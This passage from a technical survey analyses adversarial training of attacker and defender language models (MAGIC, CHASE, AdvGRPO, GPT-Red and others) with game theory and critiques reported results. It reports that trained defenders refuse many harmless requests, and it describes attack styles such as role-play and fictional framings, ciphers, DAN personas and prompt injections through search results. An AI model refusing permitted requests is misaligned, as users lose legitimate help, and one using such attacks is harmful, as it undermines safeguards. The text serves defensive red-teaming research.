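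*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) also makes the defender the leader. The developer commits to a budget for testing and repair, and attackers then decide how hard to search for flaws. They give up once the discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate reaches a threshold, which rises with the value of an exploit and falls with the cost of searching. As with the ambiguous prompt, the defender benefits by making attacks unprofitable.

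### Prompts that the attacker never sends

Condition 1 covers every prompt, but the defender's updates use only prompts that the current attacker sends. Majumdar and Chavan give conditions under which repeated testing would still cover a finite set of N attacks:

- Every attack that still works has at least a probability ε of turning up in each round.
- Training fixes each discovered attack before the next round.
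- Later training preserves earlier fixes.

The probability that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. Suppose a million prompts break the defender and the attacker writes each with a probability of one in a million. If a MAGIC batch holds 64 seeds, a defender block uses 960 attacks, and each of these prompts has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a given block. Under this bound, we would need about 19,000 blocks to guarantee with 99% confidence that none of the prompts still works, but MAGIC trains its defender for about seven blocks.

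Generalisation can greatly shorten this. With 1,000 equally likely attacks and one attempt per round, the formulas in the same paper give an average of about 7,500 rounds if each repair fixes one attack, but 29 if the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair fixes a whole family. Whether training can cover the space of prompts therefore depends mainly on how far the defender generalises from the attacks it sees.

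Reinforcement learning can violate the first condition, because it concentrates the attacker on prompts that have already succeeded. Majumdar and Chavan show that the chance of finding an attack may shrink over time, as long as the chances across all rounds add up to infinity. If the chance is 10% in the first round, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on, the attacker will eventually find the attack. If the chance starts at 10% and halves every round, there is an 81% chance that the attacker never finds it.

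Shared weights may cause the third condition to fail. In the two-style game, training circles because the defender does not preserve its repairs, losing protection against role-play while it learns to resist ciphers. If the set of prompts is unlimited, then at every point in training there may be some attack that still works, even if training eventually fixes each one.

### What MAGIC's training reached

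The table gives attack success rates (in per cent) for Qwen2.5-7B on adversarial prompts. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless WildJailbreak requests written to look like attacks.

| Defender | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5 | 70.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 | 99.2 |
| Self-RedTeam | 25.5 | 44.2 | 32.3 | 23.7 | 98.0 |
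| MAGIC | 2.3 | 19.8 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 96.8 |
| MAGIC without the supervised start | 0.1 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 87.6 |
| Fine-tuned attacker, then frozen | 1.2 | 12.7 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 91.6 |
| No attacker | 0.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 49.6 |

MAGIC is much safer than Self-RedTeam here and answers almost as many harmless requests. However, its WildJailbreak figure for Llama-3.1-8B is 14.7% in the main results but 28.1%, worse than Self-RedTeam's 21.4%, in the ablation table. The WildJailbreak figure for training without an attacker also varies, between 2.4% and 12.7%.

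The run with a frozen attacker is a control that the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame experiments lack. Its defender was about as safe as MAGIC's or safer, so the adapting attacker did not lower attack success on these benchmarks, but it did make the defender less likely to refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, MAGIC's defender complied with 95% and the frozen-attacker defender with 81%. On Llama, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the frozen-attacker defender only 2.8% of the time, but it answered only 68% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 96% for MAGIC's. If both methods used the same total number of steps, the frozen-attacker defender also had twice as many updates, which could explain some of its extra refusals.

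The coverage problem also affects harmless requests. The defender trained without an attacker, only on plain requests, refused half of the harmless requests that looked like attacks.

Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved early on and then struggled to find better attacks. They conclude that the game stabilises and reaches an equilibrium. A further test, with 600 harmful requests and one rewrite per request, suggests that the attacker more likely got stuck. Against the original Qwen model, the trained attacker succeeded 58% of the time and an untrained one 37%. Against MAGIC's defender, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%, a difference small enough to be chance, so training had given the attacker no measurable advantage against its own opponent.

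Better attacks against MAGIC's defender did exist. TAP, a search method that has an untrained Qwen model revise prompts using the target's replies, succeeded on 36% of HarmBench requests. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies, succeeded on 55%. These rates were down from 64% and 75% before training, but a defender at the equilibrium in Theorem 3.2 would give no unsafe answers.

The attacker may have stopped improving because GRPO gets no learning signal from attack success when every attack in a group fails. If each attack succeeds independently 9% of the time, all four attacks in a group fail for 69% of seeds. For those seeds, the attacker can learn only from differences in the refusal or format rewards.

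### CHASE and its shrinking gains

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains in much longer rounds. In each round, the attacker makes a full pass over 1,000 requests, and the defender then trains on the attacks that worked. The attacker is given no examples of jailbreaks. The attacker's reward is the product of two scores, one for getting past the defender and one for how well the answer serves the original request, so it is zero if either score is zero. The defender, Llama-3.1-8B, trains with GRPO and then with supervised fine-tuning on its best refusals and on ordinary helpful answers.

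The main measure is the StrongREJECT score, which is 0 for a refusal and otherwise rises to 1 as the answer becomes more convincing and specific. The second column of the table shows the average score over five kinds of attack that the defender never trained on. The other columns describe CHASE's own attacker.

| Round | Score of unseen attacks | Attacker's prompts not refused | Convincingness of the answers (1 to 5) | Attacker's score |
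|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.479 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.272 | 51% | 4.79 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 62% | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 76% | 2.38 | 0.22 |

The shrinking gains are compatible with an approaching equilibrium but are weak evidence for one, although Markasserithodi and colleagues call them "the characteristic signature of a converging adversarial game". The three rounds removed 43%, 40% and 29% of the score that remained. A process that removed 40% every time would also show shrinking gains, and so would ordinary training on a fixed set of attacks.

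The attacker's results fit a weakening attacker at least as well as they fit an equilibrium. By round 3 the attacker avoided refusal more often than before, but the answers it obtained contained little of use. An attacker at equilibrium would have no way to improve, but PAIR, which has a language model revise its prompt after each reply, found stronger attacks. On requests from the BeaverTails dataset, the round-3 attacker scored 0.128, while PAIR scored 0.305 against the round-2 defender and 0.218 against the round-3 defender. PAIR has the advantage of several tries, but its results still show that CHASE's attacker was missing stronger prompts. Weaker attacks also give the defender less to learn from, which by itself would make the gains shrink.

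An attacker that becomes less effective has not necessarily lost diversity. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) set 0.75 in advance as the threshold for a loss of diversity, and one run still measured 1.08 after four rounds.

CHASE also provides direct evidence on coverage. When Markasserithodi and colleagues replaced the attacker's prompts with stored PAIR attacks and changed nothing else in the defender's training, PAIR's score on BeaverTails fell from 0.629 to 0.080, but the score of PAP, which relies on persuasion, stayed at about 0.47. Training on the CHASE attacker's prompts reduced PAIR's score less, to 0.451, but halved PAP's to 0.241. The defender generalised further from attacks that the CHASE attacker had discovered than from attacks produced by a single fixed method.

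Training also undid some existing protection. Before training, the model refused 92% of JailbreakBench requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. After round 1 it refused 77%, and two more rounds raised this only to 79%.

Attack scores may have fallen partly because the defender refuses more requests in general. After round 1 it still answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test, but it complied with only 44% of XSTest's harmless questions and 8% of those set in safe contexts such as games and fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues report these figures for the first round, so we can't tell from them how much of the later improvement came from refusing more requests.

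## AdvGRPO: how often to switch sides, and attackers that narrow

MAGIC switches sides every 15 steps, and CHASE after a full pass over its requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft released AdvGRPO in June 2026. It switches every 10 steps, and an ablation compares this with switching at every step. They mainly wanted to make GRPO work for co-training, after AdvGame's runs with it had been unstable. AdvGRPO had a different problem, which was that its attacker's prompts became more and more alike during training.

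### Separate scores and a trained attacker

The attacker is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 or 14 billion parameters. It first trains alone against GPT-4.1, which raises its success rate on held-out requests from 16% to 73% for the smaller model and from 23% to 79% for the larger one. Co-training then pairs it with a standard Qwen2.5-7B defender. Both players train LoRA adapters at the same learning rate, and GPT-4.1 acts as judge, giving three scores between 0 and 1:

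- The attack score measures how well the answer serves the harmful request. The attacker receives this score and the defender receives 1 minus it.
- The prompt score measures whether the attacker's prompt is faithful to the request, follows the assigned strategy and reads well. Only the attacker receives it, at half weight.
- The helpfulness score measures answers to harmless requests. Only the defender receives it.

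With the attack score alone, the game would be zero-sum. But the prompt score enters only the attacker's reward, as the penalty for disguise does in the ambiguous-prompt game, so the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria may differ.

AdvGRPO normalises each of the attacker's scores within a group before adding them, whereas ordinary GRPO would add the scores first and then normalise the sum. The table shows the difference for a group of four prompts, only one of which had any success.

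| Prompt | Attack score | Prompt score | Scores added first | Scores normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.35 | −1.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.58 | 1.23 |

If the trainer adds the scores before normalising them, prompt 4 becomes less likely even though it was the only one that worked. Normalising each kind of score before adding them gives prompt 4 clearly the highest total. The order makes much less difference for the defender, because each of its groups has only one kind of score.

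AdvGRPO then rescales the combined values to unit variance across the batch, so the prompt scores alone still produce an update of normal strength when every attack in the batch fails completely. The attacker can keep changing, but only towards more faithful and better-written prompts.

The table gives the defender results from the June version, in per cent. The first four columns are attack success rates.

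| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Disguised harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 0.9 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 1.5 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 69.6 |

These are large reductions, but the defender also refuses more than a quarter of harmless requests that look like attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is because the harmless requests in training were all plain. They also report lower attack success than AdvGame on every benchmark, but they took AdvGame's figures from its paper, which used a different judge. Even for the untrained model, attack success on HarmBench is 18.8% in their paper and 31.6% in AdvGame's, so small differences between the methods mean little.

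### The ablation

The October revision includes an ablation with three seeds per variant. Attack success on HarmBench was 4.9 ± 1.2% when the players switched every 10 steps and 6.0 ± 1.8% when they switched every step. If the spreads are standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in favour of switching every step to about 5 points in favour of switching every 10. The experiment gives no good evidence that how often the players switch matters, but it could easily have missed an effect of a few points. The WildJailbreak results are even less informative because of the large spreads between seeds mentioned earlier.

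Starting with an untrained attacker did more harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that blocking weak attacks is easier than finding good ones, so the defender wins too early. Attack scores then stay near zero, and neither player learns much from them.

The ablation runs stopped after 300 steps, but rewards in the main run settled only at about step 500, so the variants were probably still changing when they were compared. A variant that merely learns faster would look better at step 300, even if both variants would end up with equally good defenders.

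### Head starts, blocks and learning speeds

The timescale ratio τ of Fiez and Ratliff compares learning rates, so a head start or a long block of its own does not make the attacker the faster player in their sense. AdvGRPO has equal learning rates and equal blocks, so its nominal τ is 1 however well the attacker was trained beforehand.

A head start changes only where training begins. In the second quadratic game, the spurious point attracts training from every starting point when τ is 1. With η = 0.1, each simultaneous step shrinks the spiral by about 4%. Starting the attacker ten times as far out delays arrival at the spurious point by about 55 steps, and the defender ends up no better.

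A head start for the attacker can still matter with language models, because starting with a weak attacker hurt training in the ablation. The head start can also determine which of several stable points training reaches.

Longer blocks have a different effect, which is easiest to see in the two-style game. There, a block of N steps equals one alternating step of size Nη, and Bailey and colleagues showed that alternating updates cycle. With η = 0.1 and blocks of 10, the pair still follows a closed orbit, but a lap takes 60 steps per player instead of 63, and the orbit becomes an ellipse 1.7 times as long as it is wide. At the same η, blocks of 20 or more send the pair outwards.

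In the first quadratic game, the developer wants training to converge to the origin. Each defender step against a frozen attacker multiplies the defender's distance from the attacker by 1.2, and each attacker step multiplies the attacker's distance from its best response by 0.9. A round in which each player takes N steps therefore multiplies areas in parameter space by (1.2 × 0.9)^N = 1.08^N. This is above 1 for every N, so training with equal blocks doesn't converge at any block length. As shown earlier, training does converge with two attacker steps per defender step, because the attacker then moves faster relative to the defender.

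Block length can matter, though. In the second quadratic game with η = 0.1, training with equal blocks of up to 13 steps converges to the spurious point, but with blocks of 14 or more the players overshoot it and training moves away. A long attacker block gives the attacker time to move away from that point before the defender responds. The effect depends on the game and the step size, so a developer can't rely on long blocks instead of raising τ.

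### Attacks that grow more alike

Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that their attacker's prompts lost variety during training. In the examples from the 14B attacker, every prompt began with "Imagine you" and asked for a scene from a novel. They added a bonus for unpredictability in the first five tokens, where the attacker commits to a strategy. With a moderate bonus, the wording varied more, but every example was about a documentary. A slightly stronger bonus made the prompts incoherent.

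In November 2026, Chris Tava measured this narrowing in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. He trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker with GRPO against a Phi-4-mini defender trained with DPO. Each round has two attacker updates and then one defender update, and the attacker's learning rate is ten times the defender's, so the attacker is nominally much faster. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, and it has no head start.

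After each attacker update, Tava has the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar meaning point in similar directions. The spread for one request is the average cosine distance between its prompts. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) is then

ADR = total spread of the trained attacker / total spread of the untrained attacker,

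added up over the requests for which both attackers wrote at least two valid prompts. A value of 0.75 means that the attacker has lost a quarter of its original spread.

The table shows ADR for each run, together with the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender.

| After round | Run 1: ADR | Run 1: success | Run 2: ADR | Run 2: success | Run 3: ADR | Run 3: success |
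|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.08 | 42% | 0.84 | 4% | 0.79 | 35% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 92% | 0.77 | 38% | 0.79 | 58% |
| 12 | 0.63 | 85% | 0.61 | 58% | 0.63 | 77% |

In run 2, diversity rose to 1.66 after two updates before falling, so a very short experiment would have suggested that training makes attacks more varied.

The original plan was to count a run as narrowed if the whole 95% confidence interval for ADR was below 0.75 and the attacks were still effective. All three runs met these conditions only at round 12, when training stopped. Tava stopped it partly for budget reasons, but had already seen that the latest intervals for all three runs were below the threshold. Diversity fluctuates between checkpoints, so stopping after a low reading can exaggerate the decline. Run 1 had already fallen to 0.66 at update 16 before recovering to 0.83 at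 update 18. The upper ends of the final intervals were only 0.05 to 0.07 below the threshold, about as much as ADR typically changed from one checkpoint to the next.

The final checks used newly sampled prompts but the same attackers and 26 requests, and about half to three quarters of the texts matched those from the previous checkpoint, so the checks can't correct for the choice of stopping time. Tava had set aside 208 test requests but never used them.

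Attack length explains part of the decline, because the attackers wrote longer prompts as training went on, and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing prompts of similar length raises the final values to between 0.68 and 0.72. The intervals for these values extend above 0.75 but stay below 1, so some narrowing remains, although its size is uncertain.

ADR is also a poor guide to how many strategies the attacker uses. All three runs lost a similar amount of spread, but 79% of the last batch of successful attacks in run 1 used a hypothetical or fictional framing, while no strategy accounted for more than 32% in run 3. By entropy, run 1's successful attacks near the end were about as diverse as an even mix of two strategies, and run 3's were about as diverse as an even mix of four.

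The experiment does not show that co-training causes narrowing, because it has no comparison run with a frozen defender. Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Self-RedTeam, where an attacker trained against a fixed opponent kept losing diversity while the self-play attacker stayed varied. One possible explanation is that the defender learned too slowly in Tava's runs, where the attacker's median success rate against the current defender rose from 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. A defender this far behind puts little pressure on the attacker to change its style.

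### Why rewards favour a single style

An attacker trained to maximise its average success gains nothing by keeping a second style once one style works better. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this objective itself creates the pressure to narrow, and that a KL penalty counteracts that pressure without removing it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps every style possible. Some styles can still become extremely unlikely. With Tava's penalty weight of 0.005, a style that succeeds 40% of the time becomes e^(0.1/0.005), or about 485 million, times as likely as one that started out equally common but succeeds 30% of the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this ratio even larger.

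*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a network may be unable to represent the optimal broad distribution. Learning to repeat one successful output is much easier, so training with a small penalty tends to produce that. But a weak penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because AdvGRPO's penalty weights are 10 to 20 times as large as Tava's and its attacks also narrowed.

### Flat curves around a narrow attacker

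In the two-style game, an attack causes harm 10% of the time against the matching guard and 60% against the wrong one. If the attacker has narrowed to writing only role-play, the defender learns to guard against role-play, and harm settles at 10%. The attacker never samples a cipher, so training never rewards it for using one. Both reward curves are flat, yet the attacker could raise harm to 60% by switching to ciphers. Harm would be 35% at the Nash equilibrium, so the measured rate is low because the attacker is weak.

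This can happen even if the attacker doesn't lose a style completely. If it uses role-play 60% of the time and never adjusts, the defender still does best by guarding only against role-play. Measured harm settles at 30%, but a new attacker can again reach 60%. In a game with cycling incentives, a particular mix of styles is needed to keep the defender balanced, so an attacker that cannot hold or restore that mix cannot play its equilibrium strategy.

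Language models can play mixed strategies because they sample their outputs, but they may be slow to return to a style they have stopped using. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that when policy gradients are applied to softmax probabilities, the update to an option's score is proportional to the option's current probability. An option that has become rare therefore grows slowly, even when it would now earn a high reward.

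Suppose the defender guards only against role-play and the attacker writes ciphers 0.1% of the time. With exact policy gradients and a step size of 0.1, the attacker needs about 10,000 steps to raise that share to 50%. With multiplicative weights, which do not shrink the update for rare actions, it needs about 140. After 500 policy-gradient steps, the share would still be 0.105%. A developer who stopped there would see flat curves, even though the two models would be in a slow part of a cycle.

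GRPO gives a rare success extra weight, but the attacker has to sample it first. With 16 prompts per request, as in Tava's experiment, an attack style with a 0.1% probability appears in only about 1.6% of groups. Averaging the policy over the run may not help either. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, Hennes and colleagues found that the time average of softmax policy gradients missed the Nash equilibrium, while the average under a continuous-time relative of multiplicative weights reached it.

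In AdvGRPO, the trained attacker wins at first, and the defender starts to catch up after seven or eight alternations. The rewards then level off, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe as "an equilibrium where neither can improve". They choose the final checkpoint where the attack reward flattens. This plateau is consistent with an equilibrium, but it would also appear if the attacker could produce only a few styles of attack and the defender had learned to stop them.

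The benchmark results suggest that the defenders learned to resist more than stories about novels. Persona prompts from DAN succeeded 39% of the time before training and 4% to 7% afterwards. Some of this improvement may come from a general tendency to refuse unusual prompts, since the same defenders refused many disguised harmless requests. A defender can therefore become more resistant to attack styles that its attacker never uses, but the reward curves do not measure this.

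GAN training has a similar problem. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, note that the two networks' losses correlate poorly with training progress. The duality gap is instead the harm a best-responding attacker could cause minus the harm that would remain against a best-responding defender, which equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. In the example with only role-play, the gap is 60% − 10% = 50 points, even though both curves are flat. However, a trainer can only estimate these best responses, and if the search misses the cipher attack, the estimated gap would be zero.

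Changing the defender more often or by larger amounts might keep the attacker from settling on one style. *Active Attacks* periodically gives the target model further safety training so that familiar attacks stop earning rewards. Tava's defender received 12 updates, but they were too weak to stop the attacker's success from rising. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against many defenders at once, which makes it less likely to rely on a single attack that works everywhere.

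## GPT-Red: one attacker against many defenders

A defender that trains only against the current attacker can lose its protection against earlier ones, and an attacker that faces a single defender can settle on one style of attack. Training against a population is meant to prevent both problems. The trainer keeps several opponents, often including old versions, and each learner must do well against a mix of them. The idea goes back to fictitious play, a method from 1951. OpenAI used population training in 2026 with GPT-Red, an attacker model that searches for weaknesses in the company's other models.

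### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play as a way to compute equilibria. Each round has three steps:

1. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each option so far.
2. Each player treats those shares as the opponent's mixed strategy and picks a best response to them.
3. Both players add the new choices to the counts.

Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the shares approach equilibrium in every zero-sum game with finitely many options.

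In the two-style game, harm is 10% when the defender guards against the attacker's style and 60% when it guards against the other. If both players start with role-play and repeat their last choice when two options tie, the defender guards against role-play for 3 rounds, then ciphers for 10, role-play for 18 and ciphers for 26.

| After round | Share of rounds spent guarding against ciphers | Worst-case harm for a defender that plays these shares |
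|---|---|---|
| 13 | 77% | 48% |
| 31 | 32% | 44% |
| 57 | 63% | 42% |

The blocks keep getting longer, but the total number of rounds grows faster, so the share approaches one half and worst-case harm approaches 35%. The defender's latest choice is always a single guard, whose worst-case harm is 60%. As with other averages over time, a developer would have to release the mixture to benefit from the theorem.

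Convergence can be slow. In this game the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√t over t rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that every zero-sum game converges at least this fast. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this with a game of ten options per player in which the rate is only t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first round. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then constructed games with a rate of t^(−1/k) for every whole number k ≥ 2. For k = 4 the game has 20 options per player, and halving the distance takes about 16 times as many rounds. These games are artificial, but slow convergence matters for language models, where each round means training a new model.

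Outside zero-sum games, even the averages may never settle. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which one player's gain is not the other's loss.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea to neural networks. In their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each option is a whole trained model. Applied to attackers and defenders, it works as follows:

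1. Start with at least one attacker and one defender. Run every attacker against every defender and record the average harm in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mix of attackers and a mix of defenders.
3. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn from the defender mix, and a new defender against attackers drawn from the attacker mix.
4. Add the new models to the table, fill in the missing results and return to step 2.

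Several older methods differ only in how they choose the mix.

| Opponents that a new model trains against | Method |
|---|---|
| The opponent that is currently learning | Ordinary co-training |
| The newest finished opponent | Iterated best response |
| All finished opponents, equally often | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium mix from the table | Double oracle |

The double oracle method solves the two-style game quickly. Suppose the table starts with a role-play attacker and a defender that guards against role-play. The defender can't improve, but the attacker would do better with ciphers, so the method adds a cipher attacker. The attacker's best choice in the larger table is ciphers, so the method adds a defender that guards against them. The table now contains the whole game. At its equilibrium, each side splits evenly between its two models, and no new model can do better. Iterated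 best response would keep cycling through the same four models.

The PSRO survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the double oracle method always reaches a Nash equilibrium in a finite game, though it may have to add every strategy first. The survey also traces part of PSRO's history to research on co-evolution, in which populations of competing programs evolve together. Those populations often cycled, or lost a trait that seemed useless and later became useful again. Researchers responded by keeping archives of old strategies.

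An archive protects against old opponents only if new models still train against them. An equilibrium mix can give an old attacker zero weight, and a new defender then gets no training against it. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every saved model a minimum probability of selection.

With large models, step 3 finds only an approximate best response. If training doesn't produce a better attacker, none may exist, or the search may have been too weak to find one. Bighashdel and colleagues cite the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for this outcome. It means only that the search found no better response with the computation available.

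### The Red Teaming Game

*Red Teaming Game* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied PSRO to language models well before the systems in the previous sections. Its attacker and defender each have 3 billion parameters, and their conversations last three turns. The opening prompt comes from a human-written dataset, and the attacker writes the next two. A separate model scores each answer for toxicity, and harmful answers score above zero. The attacker's reward is this score plus a bonus for diversity, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's, so the game is zero-sum.

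In each iteration, a new attacker starts from the same fine-tuned model and trains with PPO on about 20,000 dialogues against defenders drawn from the saved population. A new defender then does the same against the saved attackers. Ma and colleagues call the table of saved models the meta-game, and their solver uses it to choose the mixes for the next iteration.

Ma and colleagues claim that this process converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their proof treats it as a generalised form of fictitious play, which allows errors in the best responses if they vanish over time. The proof assumes that each new model achieves the highest possible reward, including the diversity bonus, and that the weight of this bonus shrinks to zero. Training a language model with PPO does not guarantee the highest possible reward, so the proof describes an idealised version of the solver.

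Ma and colleagues' measurements don't close this gap. Exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 in 15 iterations, but they calculated it from the table of saved models. It therefore measures how much a player could gain by switching to another saved model, not by training a new one. An exact equilibrium of the table would score zero even if a new attacker could easily beat it. The published procedure evaluates an equal mix of the saved models, so the fall mainly shows that the best saved models were less far ahead of the average ones.

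The comparison with training against a single fixed opponent is more informative. The table gives average toxicity scores.

| Attacker | Defender | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against this attacker | −9.65 |
| Trained with the population | Trained against the fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | That fixed defender | +10.02 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | Trained with the population | −6.90 |

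Models that did well against their own training partner lost clearly to models from the populations. Each model trained on about the same number of dialogues under either method, so longer training does not explain the difference. Training the populations took many times more computation in total.

Ma and colleagues also ran attackers and defenders from different iterations against each other. Later attackers succeeded more often, and later defenders failed less often. Against the untrained defender, the initial attacker succeeded about 40% of the time and the last attacker about 70%. Against the last defender, the last attacker succeeded about 10% of the time. Ma and colleagues treat this last pair as the approximate equilibrium, but the table alone does not rule out further improvement from a sixteenth iteration.

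### GPT-Red's training loop

GPT-Red works on a far larger scale and mostly on a different kind of attack. A prompt injection is an instruction that tries to override those of the user or developer. It can arrive in a chat message, or in a web page, e-mail or file that an AI agent reads while doing a task. In *GPT-Red*, which OpenAI released in July 2026, the company's researchers describe the loop:

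1. The trainer picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker, and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one search result.
2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, sees how it reacts, and submits a final attack.
3. Automatic checks give the attacker no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender resumes its task with the final attack in place. The trainer discards the earlier drafts.
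5. The trainer scores both sides and updates both models with reinforcement learning.

Step 2 changes the order of play. MAGIC's attacker writes its prompt without testing the defender, whereas GPT-Red can test it first, as people can with a released model. GPT-Red therefore learns a rule for responding to whichever defender it meets, and acts as the follower within each episode. The defender still isn't a full Stackelberg leader, because its updates don't account for how the attacker's rule will change in later training.

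The rewards are typically asymmetric. When an agent is working on a task, the attacker scores if it achieves its goal, and the defender scores only if it both resists the attack and finishes the task. If the attack fails but distracts the defender from its work, neither side scores. The attacker therefore gains nothing by merely causing confusion, the concern that led Paulus and colleagues to give up a zero-sum reward in AdvGame. Because these rewards are not zero-sum, the guarantee for fictitious play no longer applies, and the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria can differ, as with the ambiguous prompt. For some simpler tasks, a program checks whether the defender broke a rule, and the rewards are often exact opposites.

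GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against GPT-5.5 and a suite of earlier models. OpenAI says the defenders trained at the same time as the attacker, so they presumably started as copies of these models and kept learning. If some of them stayed frozen, GPT-Red was partly learning a best response to a fixed population. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent production GPT-5 model, and OpenAI calls it the largest published safety run of its kind.

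### Evidence against pure cycling

The published learning curves come from smaller controlled experiments, not the full GPT-Red run. The attacker was an internal model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5-series model. The attacker had to make the defender break a rule set by a higher-priority message.

Attack success against the defender repeatedly rose and then dipped. OpenAI's researchers link the dips to the defender learning to resist a strategy, which forced the attacker to find another. Simple attempts to override the instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks, including text that imitates the defender's reasoning, came later.

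Repeated rises and falls in attack success could also come from the circling in the two-style game, but testing saved attackers against saved defenders can distinguish the two explanations. The table below takes the attacker and defender from four equally spaced points on one lap of an orbit with radius 0.45 and gives the harm for every pairing.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
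|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 45% | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| Attacker 2 | 45% | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| Attacker 3 | 25% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Attacker 4 | 25% | 45% | 45% | 25% |

A training plot shows only the diagonal, where harm alternates between 45% and 25%. The columns show that the attackers have made no overall progress, because attackers 3 and 4 do better than attackers 1 and 2 against two defenders and worse against the other two.

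OpenAI found instead that later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved version of the defender, with few reversals. A pure orbit cannot produce this pattern, because an attacker on an orbit loses its old style whenever it learns a new one. Elaborate attacks appeared late in training, which also suggests that the attacker accumulated skill.

A smaller cycle could still be present. If attacker 3 in the table gained more than 20 points of general skill over attacker 2, it would do better against all four defenders even though its preferred style had reversed. Ma and colleagues refer to a similar idea, the hypothesis that real games resemble a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents how much strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles.

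The defender's progress supports the same conclusion. Its average robustness on tests outside the training data rose almost steadily and ended higher than with attackers whose weights never changed. Those frozen attackers were prompted language models, some of which could test drafts, and none had been trained to attack. The comparison therefore shows that a trained attacker helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from its continued adaptation and how much from its greater skill. In MAGIC, where the frozen attacker had some training, letting the attacker keep adapting did not reduce attack success on the benchmarks.

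A defender's average robustness can also rise while it loses robustness to some attacks. If it becomes 30 percentage points more robust to each of two kinds of attack and 20 points less robust to a third, its average over the three rises by about 13 points.

The clearest check for forgetting would be to test every attacker against every defender and compare each attacker's success rate across successive defenders. OpenAI mainly tests later attackers against earlier defenders. Testing earlier attackers against later defenders would show whether the defenders still resist them. In the orbit above, attacker 1 succeeds 45% of the time against defender 1, 25% against defenders 2 and 3, and 45% again against defender 4, which has lost the protection.

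OpenAI's releases provide some evidence of this kind. When researchers replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against a series of GPT models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on newer models. But because these attacks came from a new attacker, they test whether newer models are stronger in general, not whether a newer model has lost protection against attacks its predecessors learned to resist.

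A full table would also give a lower bound on exploitability. If an older attacker beat the final defender more often than the final attacker did, the final pair could not be a Nash equilibrium. If no older attacker did, that would be weaker evidence that the pair is an equilibrium, because a newly trained attacker might still beat the defender more often.

If a later attacker does better against a given defender, the attacker trained with that defender was not playing a best response to it. The near-monotonic improvement across attackers therefore shows that most of the earlier pairs were not at equilibrium, but we can't infer from it how much the last attacker could still gain.

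### Why one defender was not enough

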